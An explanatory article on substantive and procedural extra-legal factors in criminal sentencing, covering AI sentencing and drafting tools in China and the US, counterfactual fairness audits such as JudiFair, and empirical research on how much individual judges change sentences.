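# Substantive and procedural extra-legal factors in criminal sentencing, and why AI audits rarely test the procedural ones

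## Sentencing, extra-legal factors and fairness audits

At sentencing, a court decides the punishment for a defendant it has found guilty. The law lists the considerations that may make the punishment heavier or lighter, but sentences can also vary with things outside that list, such as the defendant's ethnicity or which judge hears the case. Researchers call these extra-legal factors. Courts and prosecutors now use AI systems in work related to sentencing. Developers train many of these systems on past judgments, so the systems can reproduce the influence of extra-legal factors. A fairness audit is a structured test for that influence.

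In a hypothetical case, a man walks into an unlocked office in a Chinese city and steals a laptop and some cash, worth 8,000 yuan in all. Police arrest him a week later. He confesses, returns everything and has no earlier conviction, and the judge sentences him to eight months in prison. In a second version, the man has no job or savings but all else is unchanged, and the judge gives him ten months. In a third, he still has his job, but a different judge hears the case and also gives him ten months. The theft is the same in all three versions, and the extra two months are due to poverty in the second and to the allocation of cases in the third.

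### How a court sets a sentence

For a theft of this size, the statutory punishment under China's Criminal Law is up to three years' imprisonment or a lighter penalty such as short-term detention. Within that range, the judge first sets a benchmark punishment based on the basic facts of the offence, here mainly the value taken. Aggravating facts such as a previous conviction raise the benchmark, and mitigating facts such as a confession or the return of the property lower it. The judge then considers the case as a whole and pronounces the declared punishment, which is the sentence the defendant serves. Shanghai's 206 System, a case-handling program for police, prosecutors and courts, extracts all three kinds of punishment, among other data, from case documents for machine learning, according to the University of Oxford's *China* (2025), a country survey of AI in criminal justice.

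US federal judges instead calculate an advisory guideline range from the category of offence and the category of defendant. They weigh that range together with other factors in the federal sentencing statute, and may sentence above or below it. Those factors include "the need to avoid unwarranted sentence disparities" among defendants with similar records and similar conduct (reproduced in training material from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers [NACDL], 2024).

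Guidelines narrow judges' discretion but leave much of it in place. For example, a confession might deserve less credit if it came only after the police had found the laptop, and two careful judges can lawfully disagree about how much less. A gap between two sentences for similar thefts is therefore weak evidence that either judge did something wrong, but many such gaps are more concerning. The legal scholar Shi calls the large differences between judges and regions in similar cases in China "a chronic and stubborn disease", and greater consistency was one of the aims of the country's 206 System.

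### Legal and extra-legal factors

A legal factor is a feature of a case that the law recognises as a reason for a heavier or lighter sentence, and an extra-legal factor is one that the law does not recognise in this way. In the invented theft, the value of the goods, the confession, the returned laptop and the clean record are legal factors. The man's poverty is a substantive extra-legal factor, meaning that it concerns the crime or the people involved in it. The identity of the judge is a procedural extra-legal factor because it concerns the decision process.

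Whether a factor is extra-legal depends on the offence. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces JudiFair, a dataset of Chinese criminal cases for testing large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots). One of its tests is whether a defendant's occupation changes the sentence a model proposes. For most crimes it should not. But when the crime is accepting bribes, the defendant's position may be part of what the law punishes, and a model that reacts to it may be applying the law. The paper therefore excludes certain crimes from the tests of certain factors, since an audit that included them would report some lawful distinctions as bias.

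A thief with savings can compensate the victim, who may then forgive him, and a Chinese court may lawfully count both in his favour. A thief without savings can therefore get a longer sentence. To isolate the direct effect of poverty, an auditor has to hold compensation and forgiveness fixed. The audit could then find no effect even if poor defendants get longer sentences because they are less able to compensate victims and obtain forgiveness.

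### Where AI enters sentencing

The best-known use in the United States is the risk score, which estimates the chance that a person will offend again. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem*, a legal study of AI in courts, describes COMPAS, a commercial product that many US jurisdictions use before trial, at sentencing and during supervision. COMPAS works from a questionnaire and the person's criminal history. Race is not an input, but *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that the scores were biased against Black defendants. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS at sentencing if the score does not determine the sentence, the judge gives independent reasons, and the presentence report includes a warning about the tool's limitations.

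Judges who receive a risk score must still decide how long the sentence should be, but several Chinese tools suggest a length. According to the University of Oxford, a district court in Zibo, Shandong Province, introduced sentencing software as early as 2006. Some later programs do little more than look up past sentences. In a drunk-driving case, the judge selects facts such as the blood alcohol level and the damage caused, and the program displays the average sentence in similar past cases. Xiao Baogong, a commercial system, suggests penalties to prosecutors and judges, who are free to ignore them.

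The 206 System also learns from past verdicts. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) provides some evidence on how people respond to it, using data from Shanghai's prosecution service. The system recommends a sentence based on more than 50 variables, "from the suspect's employment history to whether victims have forgiven the accused". Forgiveness is a mitigating fact in Chinese practice. Employment history is much harder to justify in an ordinary theft case, so the system explicitly uses a plausible extra-legal factor as an input.

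Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support, against 65.6% of those made without it. Prosecutors may use the system more readily in routine cases, where judges would agree with them anyway, so the gap does not establish that the software brings prosecutors closer to what judges consider right. In their fieldwork, Wu and Lin also found that prosecutors who saw the system's number first had great difficulty moving away from it, even when the facts of the case might have warranted a different sentence. Because of this anchoring, a skew in the recommendation can survive human review. Defence lawyers are badly placed to catch it, since they have no access to the system and often do not know that the prosecutor is using it.

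Other software compares a sentence that the judge has in mind, or has already written, with sentences in similar cases. The high court of Jiangsu Province runs a platform that predicts a sentence from the case file, calculates how far the actual sentence departs from the prediction, and warns when the departure exceeds a fixed threshold. The American counterpart, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Judiciary Sentencing Information* (JSIN), is an online database that shows judges past sentences for similarly situated defendants, with no AI prediction. The Commission tells judges to consider it only after they have worked out the guideline range. Soon after its release, the law firm Carlton Fields objected in *Sentencing Commission Data Tool Is Deeply Flawed* that JSIN computed its averages and medians from prison sentences alone. If probation is common for an offence, leaving it out makes the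 typical sentence look harsher than it is.

Courts have used language models mainly for drafting, and Shenzhen's courts have gone furthest. They launched a system for civil and commercial cases in June 2024 and later extended it to administrative and criminal cases. By 31 August 2026 it had helped to draft 678,000 documents, according to a white paper cited in the Guangdong newspaper article *从辅助办案到数智原生* (吴, 2026). That count covers all kinds of case, so it doesn't show how often the system is used in criminal sentencing. The judge reaches a preliminary decision, the model drafts reasoning to support it, and the judge revises the draft, according to Liu Zhuang, a University of Hong Kong law professor who has followed the project (*AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？*, 第一财经, 2026).

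On that account, the model never picks the number of months. Liu still sees a risk that he and other researchers call the echo of bias. A fluent set of reasons from the model may harden a judge's first view, when writing the reasons unaided might have exposed its weakness. He says there is not yet sufficient evidence for this concern, but it deserves auditors' attention because the Shenzhen approach is spreading. Zheng (2026), in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, reported plans to extend the system to dozens more Chinese cities. China's Supreme People's Court is testing its own model in some intermediate and basic courts and drafting rules for AI-assisted adjudication, as it announced in November in *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (最高人民法院, 2026).

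Official policy in China keeps the decision with the judge. The main text, *关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见* (最高人民法院, 2022), is the Supreme People's Court's opinions on judicial AI. It allows AI results to serve only as a reference, never to replace a judge's ruling, but encourages similar-case recommendations, drafting aids and warnings about deviant judgments. *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (孟 and 刘, 2026), a newer advisory guide from the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court and three research institutions, is stricter. It advises developers to stop AI agents (programs that plan and carry out tasks by themselves) from offering "judgment suggestions" as a substitute for the judge's decision. Since sentence-suggestion tools like Shanghai's exist alongside the Shenzhen guide, an auditor in China has to find out which practice a given court follows.

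Judges elsewhere use AI, but the evidence does not show that they use it for sentencing. In a survey of US federal judges in late 2025, more than 60% of respondents had used generative AI in their judicial work, but fewer than one in four used it daily or weekly. LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026) reports that these figures come from 112 replies from 502 judges, including bankruptcy judges, who do not sentence defendants. The most common tasks were legal research, at 30%, and document review, at 15.5%, according to ABA Journal's *AI use by federal judges is broad but infrequent, new study shows*. In the European Union, *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* describes pilots for anonymising judgments and supporting drafting in Portugal, repetitive commercial rulings in Catalonia, and chatbots and internal search in the Netherlands.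 None of the pilots concerns sentencing. In South Korea, the AI roadmap that the Supreme Court adopted in December 2025 includes sentencing and the assessment of reoffending among its planned tasks, according to Oh's *Governing adjudication with AI* (2026).

Separately, researchers have run experiments in which they give a language model the facts of a case and ask it to pass sentence. Hu and colleagues did this with 16 models. Their results describe how those models behave when asked for a sentence, but the Shenzhen judges, for example, do not ask a model for one.

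### What a fairness audit does

A fairness audit checks whether a system's outputs change, or its errors grow, with features that should not matter. Suppose a court is considering a language model that suggests sentences. The auditor gives it the record of the office theft, then changes one phrase so that the defendant is unemployed instead of salaried, and submits the whole text again as a new query. The edited version is called a counterfactual prompt. A single pair proves little, because language models can answer the same text differently from one run to the next, even at the setting meant to suppress randomness. So the auditor repeats the swap across hundreds of case records and applies a statistical test. If the unemployed versions get longer sentences more often than chance would explain, the model is biased on that factor. If the answers change but neither version tends to get longer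 sentences, the problem is inconsistency, which can still lengthen the sentence suggested for an individual defendant.

An auditor with real case records can also compare the model's answers with the sentences that human judges gave. The model's answers might differ from the judges' sentences by an average of one month for salaried defendants and four months for unemployed ones. Hu and colleagues call this difference between groups imbalanced inaccuracy. But if the extra-legal factor being tested also influenced the judges, a model that reproduced their sentences perfectly would score as accurate and still be unfair.

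*JustEva* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) turned this procedure into a toolkit. The user connects a model, and the software runs it on the JudiFair cases and reports inconsistency, bias and imbalanced inaccuracy across 65 extra-legal factors. Auditing risk scores usually requires a different design, in which the auditor takes records of people whose later conduct is known and calculates, for each group, how often those who did not reoffend had received a high score. Aequitas, a general-purpose audit toolkit, makes such comparisons.

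Chinese courts have an official reason to commission such tests, because the Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinions require judicial AI to be free of discrimination and open to testing and verification. The right test depends on how a court uses the model. An audit that asks for a sentence in months suits a tool like Xiao Baogong. In Shenzhen, where the model writes reasons for a decision the judge has already made, the same audit would measure an output that the court never requests. A more useful test there would give the model the facts and the ten-month sentence, change only the defendant's employment, and check whether the drafted reasons become more severe or omit a mitigating fact.

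## Deciding which class a factor belongs to

Before writing counterfactual prompts, an auditor has to know which features of a case are worth changing and what it would mean if changing each one altered the sentence. If a model reacts to the defendant's ethnicity, he faces the same disadvantage in every courtroom, whereas if it reacts to the judge's age, his sentence depends on which judge the court assigns. Hu and colleagues organised their 65 factors around this difference in a paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

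### The four cells

JudiFair divides both substantive and procedural factors into demographic ones, which are traits of a person such as gender or religion, and non-demographic ones. It calls each factor a "label" and each state the factor can take a "label value". For example, court level is a label, and high court is one of its values.

| | Demographic | Non-demographic |
|---|---|---|
| **Substantive** (25 labels) | Gender, ethnicity, age, education or occupation of the defendant or victim | Season, time of day, and urban or rural location of the crime |
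| **Procedural** (40 labels) | Gender, ethnicity, age, religion or wealth of the judge, prosecutor or defender | Court level, court location, compulsory measures, online broadcast |

A judge's gender is a demographic trait, like a defendant's, but it counts as procedural because the judge takes part in the decision and not in the crime. Hu and colleagues classify the traits of prosecutors and defenders in the same way. Their list includes the defender's education and occupation because China allows relatives, guardians and people recommended by a work unit to act as defenders, as well as lawyers. It omits education and occupation for judges and prosecutors because Chinese law sets minimum requirements for those posts.

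Traits of judges, prosecutors and defenders make up 27 of the 40 procedural labels. The other 13 describe how the case was handled:

- **The court:** its level, its location, whether one judge or a panel sits, whether lay assessors take part, and whether the court's judicial committee (a group of senior members) discusses the case.
- **The hearing:** whether there is a pretrial conference, whether the trial is open to the public, whether the court broadcasts it online, how long the proceedings last, and whether judgment follows immediately.
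- **The defendant's position in the process:** compulsory measures before trial, appointed or private counsel, and any request that a judge step aside.

An average over all 40 labels mostly reflects the traits of the people in court, so an auditor interested in detention or court level has to look at those labels separately.

The list extends *LEEC* (2023), an earlier Chinese dataset whose labels legal experts designed from research on sentencing. Hu and colleagues added details that judgments rarely record, such as the judge's religion or anyone's sexual orientation. Their tables of test wording contain a few labels missing from the list of 65, including the number of defenders and whether a civil claim accompanies the prosecution. Anyone reusing the dataset should check which list a result is based on.

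### Three questions in order

An auditor can turn the grid into three questions:

1. Does the law make the factor relevant to this offence? If so, it is a legal factor and has no place in the grid.
2. Does it describe the crime and its parties, or the process of decision? The answer makes it substantive or procedural.
3. Is it a trait of a person? The answer makes it demographic or non-demographic.

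The legal question comes first because its answer depends on the offence, as in the bribery example. Hu and colleagues choose which cases to exclude separately for each label. When they test the defendant's education or occupation, they leave out duty crimes, such as bribery, embezzlement and abuse of power, which state officials commit in the course of their work. When they test the defendant's age, they leave out defendants under 18 or over 75, for whom the Criminal Law has special rules. When they test the victim's age, they leave out cases with victims under 18 or over 60, because sentencing guidance allows heavier penalties for killing minors or elderly people.

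Hu and colleagues exclude too much when they also drop duty crimes from their tests of the defender's education and occupation, since a defender's schooling is no part of a bribery offence. This only wastes some cases, whereas excluding too little is worse, and the paper lists no excluded offences for any of the 13 labels on the handling of the case. Some of those labels may reflect lawful considerations (higher courts tend to hear more serious cases, for instance), so the lack of exclusions does not show that they are always irrelevant.

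Whether the law makes a factor relevant can also depend on which decision the court is making. *Determinants of Sentences*, a chapter of a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, gives the example of unemployment, which a court might lawfully treat as a sign of higher risk when choosing between prison and supervision in the community, but which could be irrelevant to the length of a prison term. Hagan and Bumiller, in *Making Sense of Sentencing*, make a similar point about community ties, which may matter for bail but not for the sentence. An auditor testing the length of prison terms should therefore ask whether the law makes the factor relevant to that length.

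Legislators and sentencing commissions also change their minds about which factors should count. Maryland removed employment from its sentencing guidelines in the early 1980s because of its close association with race. Hagan and Bumiller found the law such an ambiguous guide that they stopped using the words "legal" and "extralegal" and instead sorted factors by what the public considered legitimate, using a 1977 survey of American adults. More than 80% of respondents wanted tougher sentences for offenders with a prior record, and a similar share thought that wealth or minority status should have no influence. But the survey did not ask about employment, one of the hardest factors to classify. Public opinion is also a poor standard for auditing a court's software, since the court has to apply the law even where the public disagrees.

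Prejudice can affect how a judge applies a legal factor. Pina-Sánchez, Hamilton and Tennant, in *Estimating Discrimination in Sentencing*, separate legal factors that are settled before the case reaches the judge, such as the quantity of a drug, from those the judge has to decide, such as remorse. A judge who distrusts a defendant because of his background may doubt that his remorse is genuine and lawfully refuse to reduce his sentence for it. Counterfactual prompts can miss this if the case record states that the defendant showed remorse, because the record has then already answered the question that a prejudiced judge, or a model trained on that judge's decisions, might have got wrong.

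### Hard cases

An official's occupation is a legal factor when he takes a bribe, but normally a substantive demographic factor when he steals a laptop. Even if occupation were extra-legal in the bribery case, changing it might also change the crime. JudiFair's values for occupation are unemployed, farmer and worker, and a farmer may have had no public office to abuse, so a model that changed its answer might be responding to that difference.

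Where the law grants a discount for pleading guilty, a guilty plea is a legal factor, and Pina-Sánchez and colleagues class it as one. An auditor who skipped the legal question would class it as a procedural extra-legal factor, because a plea is an event in the process. Even as a legal factor, a plea can have too much influence. *Determinants of Sentences* accepts that a plea might deserve some discount, but calls it unacceptable for the plea to determine whether a prosecutor seeks the death penalty. A useful audit would therefore test whether the reduction exceeds what the law allows, not only whether the plea changed the sentence.

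Appointed counsel is harder to classify, because it is part of the process but also indicates something about the defendant. US federal courts provide a lawyer to defendants who cannot pay for one. *Judging Federal Defense Systems* (Hartley, Freeman and Peterson) reports that about 77% of federal defendants had publicly funded representation in 2018. A model that gives longer sentences to defendants with appointed counsel might be reacting to the lawyer or to the poverty that the lawyer implies. The factor is still procedural, because the edited text is about representation. An auditor can separate the two explanations by stating the defendant's savings in both versions of the record. If the gap then disappears, the model was probably treating appointed counsel as a sign of poverty.

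The crime and the court can each be in an urban or rural area, and in practice the two locations will often match. Their effects are therefore difficult to separate in past judgments, but a prompt can change one location without changing the other. In JudiFair, the statement of the crime's location includes an instruction to ignore any conflicting description later in the record, while the statement about the court gives only its location. A reaction to the crime's location is substantive and might reflect a belief that rural crime does less harm, whereas a reaction to the court's location is procedural and might reproduce local sentencing habits. *Determinants of Sentences* notes that urban and rural courts can differ because of community standards or overcrowding. Whether such differences are acceptable depends on how one weighs uniformity against local control.

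Household registration, the Chinese record of where a person officially lives, is also hard to classify. Hu and colleagues treat it as a trait of the defendant, comparing defendants registered locally with those registered in another province. But whether a defendant counts as local depends on which court hears the case, so the same man can be a local in one court and an outsider in another. Classing registration as substantive still makes sense as long as the auditor keeps the court fixed.

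### How earlier researchers divided the factors

The term "extra-legal" used to be narrower. Hagan (1974), in *Extra-Legal Attributes and Criminal Sentencing*, reviewed twenty studies and applied the term to the defendant's race, sex, age and socio-economic status. He classed prior convictions and the nature and number of the charges as legal factors. Neither group included factors relating to the judge or the court.

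Hagan and Bumiller recount that researchers in the 1970s began to add "case-processing variables", the results of earlier steps in the case, including bail decisions, charging decisions, pleas, and recommendations from probation officers and prosecutors. Many researchers still treat these as a third group, separate from legal factors and the defendant's extra-legal traits. Hartley and colleagues, for example, include pretrial detention, plea agreements and charge reductions in their third group. Hartley and Tillyer (2019) hold that such factors confound the relationship between the other two groups and the sentence. For instance, a defendant's poverty may lead to detention, which may then affect the sentence. In *Recent Developments and New Directions in Sentencing Research*, Ulmer (2012) also describes separate lines of work on court contexts, on the individuals who work in the courtroom,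 and on victims.

*Determinants of Sentences* drew the boundary differently from Hu and colleagues. It counts bail status, type of attorney and plea as attributes of the case, along with the offence and the offender. The decision process covers where the decision is made, who makes it and how. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues (2025) divide non-legal factors into those of the offender, the judge and the court. The three schemes agree on the defendant's ethnicity and the judge's age but differ on detention.

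| Factor | Hu and colleagues | *Determinants of Sentences* | Pina-Sánchez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant's race or ethnicity | Substantive, demographic | Case attribute: offender | Non-legal: offender |
| Judge's age | Procedural, demographic | Decision process: who | Non-legal: judge |
| Court location | Procedural, non-demographic | Decision process: where | Non-legal: court and area |
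| Detention before trial | Procedural, non-demographic | Case attribute: case processing | Legal: settled beforehand or decided by the sentencing court |
| Guilty plea | Not on the list | Case attribute: case processing | Legal: settled beforehand |

According to Pina-Sánchez and colleagues, how to classify pre-trial detention depends on the court under study. In England and Wales, magistrates decide on detention before trial, so a researcher studying magistrates' sentences should treat it as a product of the magistrates' own discretion. A researcher studying Crown Court sentences should treat it as already decided when the case reaches the judge.

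These disagreements affect what an auditor reports. *Determinants of Sentences* defines discrimination as the influence of an objectionable case attribute, and disparity as different treatment of cases whose attributes are alike. If every judge gave detained defendants two extra months for no lawful reason, that would be discrimination but not disparity. Disparity without discrimination would occur if one judge gave everyone two extra months and a colleague did not. Hu and colleagues classify both effects as procedural. The detention effect falls on an identifiable group and would remain even if cases were randomly assigned, while the judge effect falls on whoever is assigned the harsher judge.

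The two-way division is most useful for explaining why two people with the same background can receive different sentences for the same crime. Hagan's 1974 list has no factor for the difference between the two judges in the hypothetical office theft. The division is less helpful for a factor like detention, which is a procedural decision but may reflect the defendant's poverty or the seriousness of the accusation. An auditor can keep the procedural class but should say whether each factor in it describes the people and institutions deciding the case or an earlier decision about the defendant.

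Some effects belong to both classes. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues note that a judge's characteristics may interact with the defendant's. For example, a model might give women shorter sentences only when the record describes the judge as male. Changing only the defendant's gender or only the judge's would produce an average that blurs this pattern, so an auditor has to vary both and compare all four combinations.

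### Other meanings of "procedural"

Hu and colleagues cite the philosophers John Rawls and Jeremy Waldron in support of testing procedural factors, but their classification has little to do with what either means by a just procedure. Rawls examined how a procedure relates to the justice of its outcome. His example of imperfect procedural justice is a criminal trial. There is a correct answer, because the defendant either committed the offence or did not, but no procedure is certain to find it. In pure procedural justice there is no separate correct answer, and following a fair procedure makes the result fair. Waldron argues that the rule of law requires certain procedures, including a hearing before an impartial tribunal where the accused can answer the evidence. The psychologist Tom Tyler, also a standard reference on procedural justice, studied how people judge their treatment by the authorities,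 including whether they had a say and whether officials showed them respect.

A test of procedural factors does not measure whether the trial was fair. A model might give the office thief eight months whether or not the record lists a defender. The test would find no effect, but trying him without a defender could still be unjust. A model's sentence can also change with the judge's age even when the court respected every right of the accused.

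In machine learning, procedural fairness usually refers to how a model reaches a decision, while distributive fairness concerns outcomes. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) defines procedural fairness for individuals and for groups. Its group measure relies on feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to an output. A later paper, *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025), found that optimising the procedural measure reduced bias in the model's decision process and also improved outcomes. Optimising the distributive measure instead made the model favour disadvantaged groups, which offset the data's bias towards advantaged ones.

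This sense of the word does not always match the one used in sentencing audits. Suppose a model adds a month to the sentence whenever the judge is over 50, for male and female defendants alike. An auditor using JudiFair would report an effect of a procedural factor, but a comparison of how the model treats men and women would show no difference.

Legal scholars have objected that the machine-learning usage of "procedural fairness" is too narrow. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) reports Xiang and Raji's argument that the term should cover the algorithm, the system around it, and how people use it. By that standard, an audit of Shanghai's 206 System would have to consider defence lawyers' lack of access to it, which editing case records would not reveal.

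## How much the judge changes the sentence

In the hypothetical office theft, a change of judge added two months to the sentence. The second judge may be harsher in every case, judges of that age or background may tend to be harsher, or this judge may have been influenced by sentencing a murderer the day before. Researchers have studied these possibilities separately, and the evidence that sentences depend on the individual judge is strong. It is less clear whether a judge's gender, race, party or career predicts severity, and the findings on passing events are fewer and more disputed.

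### Separating the judge from the cases

A judge who gives long sentences on average may be severe or may hear worse crimes. Adjusting for the recorded facts cannot rule out the second explanation, because court records never describe a crime completely. With enough cases, random assignment can rule it out, because each judge should receive about the same mix of serious and minor crimes, even in details the records omit.

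Suppose a courthouse has three judges, A, B and C, and a computer sends each new case to one of them at random. After a year each judge has sentenced 100 defendants, and their average sentences are 10, 12 and 14 months. To find out how much of this gap is real, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Check the draw. Features that were settled before any judge saw the case, such as the defendants' age, gender and schooling, should be about the same for A, B and C.
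2. Estimate how far chance alone would push the averages apart. Say that individual sentences in this courthouse have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 10 months. The average of 100 such sentences then has a standard deviation of 10/√100, or 1 month, so even three identical judges would probably end the year with slightly different averages.
3. Measure how far apart the averages actually are. Their variance is the sum of their squared distances from the overall average of 12, divided by one less than the number of judges: (4 + 0 + 4)/2 = 4.
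4. Subtract the part due to chance, which is 1² = 1. The remaining 3 is the estimated variance of the true differences between judges, and its square root gives a standard deviation of about 1.7 months.

If each judge had sentenced only 25 defendants, chance alone would produce a variance of (10/√25)² = 4, enough to account for all the variance among the same three averages. The researcher could also use a computer to shuffle the cases among the judges thousands of times and count how often the averages end up at least this far apart. That would happen in about 2% of shuffles with 100 cases per judge and about 37% with 25.

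In *Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?*, Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan used felony cases from Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, to test whether some judges treat Black and white defendants more differently than other judges do. Using a simulation of this kind, they compared the real court with one in which race had no influence. The racial gap in incarceration rates varied between judges by more than chance would explain, but the gap in sentence length did not.

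Three judges are too few for a precise estimate, so most studies pool many courthouses in a regression. The regression gives each judge a constant, called a judge fixed effect, that measures how much harsher or more lenient the judge's sentences are than those of colleagues. Adding fixed effects for courthouse and year restricts the comparison to judges working in the same place at the same time.

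In this example, the judge's influence looks small as a share of all variation in sentences but large when measured in months. Sentences within each judge's caseload have a variance of 10² = 100, while the true differences between judges have a variance of 3, so the judge accounts for only about 3% of all variation. Most of the rest comes from the cases. But a defendant assigned to judge C instead of judge A can expect about three more months in prison, after allowing for chance.

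Courts make exceptions to random assignment. In US federal courts, semi-retired "senior" judges may choose which types of case they hear. *Judicial Scarring* (Srinivasan, 2023) lists several exceptions in Cook County, where a program called "the randomizer" allocates most cases. For instance, defendants who violate probation go back to the judge who first sentenced them, and high-profile cases go to judges who are comfortable with the attention. Researchers who rely on random assignment therefore have to test whether cases were assigned randomly.

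When cases are not randomly assigned to judges, researchers can still compare each judge with colleagues who handled similar cases. In *Judges on the Benchmark*, Nguyen and Ridgeway built a separate comparison group for every judge. The judges most inclined to incarcerate did so at a rate 22 percentage points higher than their comparison groups. The groups match only on recorded features, so some of that gap could come from unrecorded differences between the cases.

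Economists also use random assignment to study how decisions such as detention before trial affect people. These studies must also assume that a judge who is harsher on average is not more lenient in particular kinds of case. Henrik Sigstad tested this assumption on more than 2,900 cases in which several judges had voted on the same defendant, in courts including the US Supreme Court and the Norwegian Court of Appeals. According to BI Norwegian Business School (2026), the results support the continued use of this method.

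### Differences within a courthouse

Until the late 1980s, US federal judges could choose almost any sentence within broad statutory limits. Horan's *Why different judges give dramatically different punishments* describes a 1974 study in which 50 judges sentenced the same hypothetical offenders. Their sentences ranged from one to ten years for a heroin dealer and from five to eighteen years for a bank robber. Congress responded to such disparities with the sentencing guidelines, which were binding at first. An early evaluation by Anderson, Kling and Stith found that the expected difference in sentence length between two judges fell from 17% (4.9 months) just before the guidelines to 11% (3.9 months) in the years after.

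In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. In December 2007, *Gall* and *Kimbrough* weakened appeal courts' control over sentences and allowed judges to depart from the guidelines because they disagreed with the policy behind them. Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, measured how inter-judge disparity changed. The public sentencing data omit judges' names, so Yang matched them to a second dataset that included the names. She dropped every courthouse where defendants' characteristics differed between judges by more than chance would explain, which left 270,334 cases in 163 courthouses.

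The table shows her estimates of the standard deviation of judge effects, in months. A figure of 5.3 means that a judge one standard deviation harsher than the courthouse average gives a similar defendant 5.3 more months.

| Period | All prison sentences | Excluding cases with mandatory minimum charges |
|---|---|---|
| October 2000 to April 2003 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| May 2003 to January 2005 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
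| January 2005 to November 2007 (after *Booker*) | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| December 2007 to September 2009 (after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*) | 5.3 | 3.3 |

Disparity doubled between the first and last periods Yang studied. She concludes that it doubled after the guidelines became advisory, but about half of the rise came before *Booker*, when the guidelines were still binding and Congress had just tightened appeal courts' review. In cases without mandatory minimum charges, the estimate for the last period is almost the same as the one just before *Booker*. The size of the disparity is therefore better established than its cause. Judges' rates of sentencing below the guideline range without a request from prosecutors fit her explanation better. The standard deviation of those rates rose from 3.2 percentage points just before *Booker* to 7.4 points after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*.

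Scott had earlier studied 2,262 cases before ten judges at the federal courthouse in Boston. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the judge's identity explained 1.4% of the variation in sentence length before *Booker* and 8.0% after *Kimbrough* and *Gall*. The gap between the more lenient and the harsher judges was more than two years. Some judges still sentenced below the guideline range in about 16% of cases, while others did so in as many as 53%. Yang objects that a share of variation is hard to convert into months and that several of Scott's models were not statistically significant. Disparity also increased more in Boston than in the average courthouse, so Scott's figures don't represent the country well.

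The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) covers 413 judges and 143,589 cases in 30 cities from 2005 to 2017. The Commission measured how far each sentence fell above or below the bottom of the guideline range, as a percentage rather than in months. If the range starts at 63 months and the judge imposes 39, for example, the difference is −38.1%. This makes the comparison less sensitive to one judge happening to receive more drug-trafficking cases than another. The Commission also left out cases in which judges had little choice, such as those where a mandatory minimum overrode the guideline range.

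The U.S. Sentencing Commission found that the average gap between a city's harshest and most lenient judge grew from 18.2 percentage points in 2005–2007 to 27.6 in 2011–2017. The standard deviation between judges rose from 5.8 to 8.3 points. The average guideline minimum is about 60 months, and 8.3% of that is about five months, close to Yang's last estimate despite the different method. In the latest period, the gap was 63.8 points in Philadelphia and 6.9 in Oklahoma City, down from 32.1 in Oklahoma City ten years earlier.

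The gap between the two most extreme judges tends to grow with the number of judges, and neither of the Commission's measures removes the part due to chance. The same problem affects *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, a report by TRAC, a research center at Syracuse University. TRAC calculated the median sentence of each of 873 judges in 159 courthouses from 2016 to 2020. In half of the courthouses, the highest and lowest medians were at least 16 months apart. Seven courthouses had no gap, and five had gaps of more than 60 months. In Philadelphia, the medians of 23 judges ranged from 0 to 64 months, so at least half of the defendants before one judge received no prison time.

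TRAC's medians are easy to understand, but they don't adjust for the seriousness of each judge's cases. They are comparable only if courts assign cases randomly, and TRAC warns that assignment is not always random. Yang's figures are a better measure of how much the judge affects the sentence, while TRAC's are more useful for finding courthouses to examine more closely.

None of these studies shows which judges' sentences are wrong. In Chicago, the average sentence fell from 10% to 28% below the guideline minimum over the Commission's three periods, while the gap between judges widened. A commentator quoted by Law360 attributed the disparity mainly to judges who wanted to be more lenient than the guidelines, which the commentator considered too severe. On that view, the way to reduce disparity is to lower the guidelines rather than make lenient judges follow the current ones.

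Part of a judge effect can also come from prosecutors. Yang's estimates for the last period fall by about 40% when she leaves out cases with mandatory minimum charges, which suggests that prosecutors' use of those charges accounts for much of the disparity. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, some prosecutors may add such charges after learning that a case has gone to a judge they consider too lenient. An auditor who changes the judge in a counterfactual prompt but keeps the charges fixed will miss how the judge's assignment affects the sentence through prosecutors' charging decisions.

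### One case file, 232 sentences

Even with random assignment, no two judges in these studies sentenced the same person. Uhl and Pickett's *Noise in judicial decision-making* (2025) avoids this problem by using a Polish examination for future judges. Each of 232 candidates received the same court file of more than 100 pages and had 390 minutes to write and justify a sentencing judgment. Earlier experiments mostly gave judges a short description of an imaginary crime, which a busy judge might not read carefully. The candidates had a strong reason to concentrate because their careers depended on the result.

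The candidates still disagreed about the type of punishment. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Those who chose the same type often disagreed about the amount, with prison terms ranging from a few months to several years. For one theft, some would have imposed a fine equal to the price of about six hamburgers, and others four months in prison.

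Uhl and Pickett call this noise, meaning unsystematic variation between judges. Unlike bias, it need not favour or harm any particular group, so an audit that reports only average differences between groups can miss it.

The Polish result is the clearest evidence that judges disagree about identical facts, though it probably overstates the disagreement in a working court. The candidates were at the start of their careers, worked alone, never saw the defendant and had no local colleagues whose habits they might have picked up. Each sentenced only one file in the exam, so the results don't show whether a severe candidate is always severe or was just severe that day.

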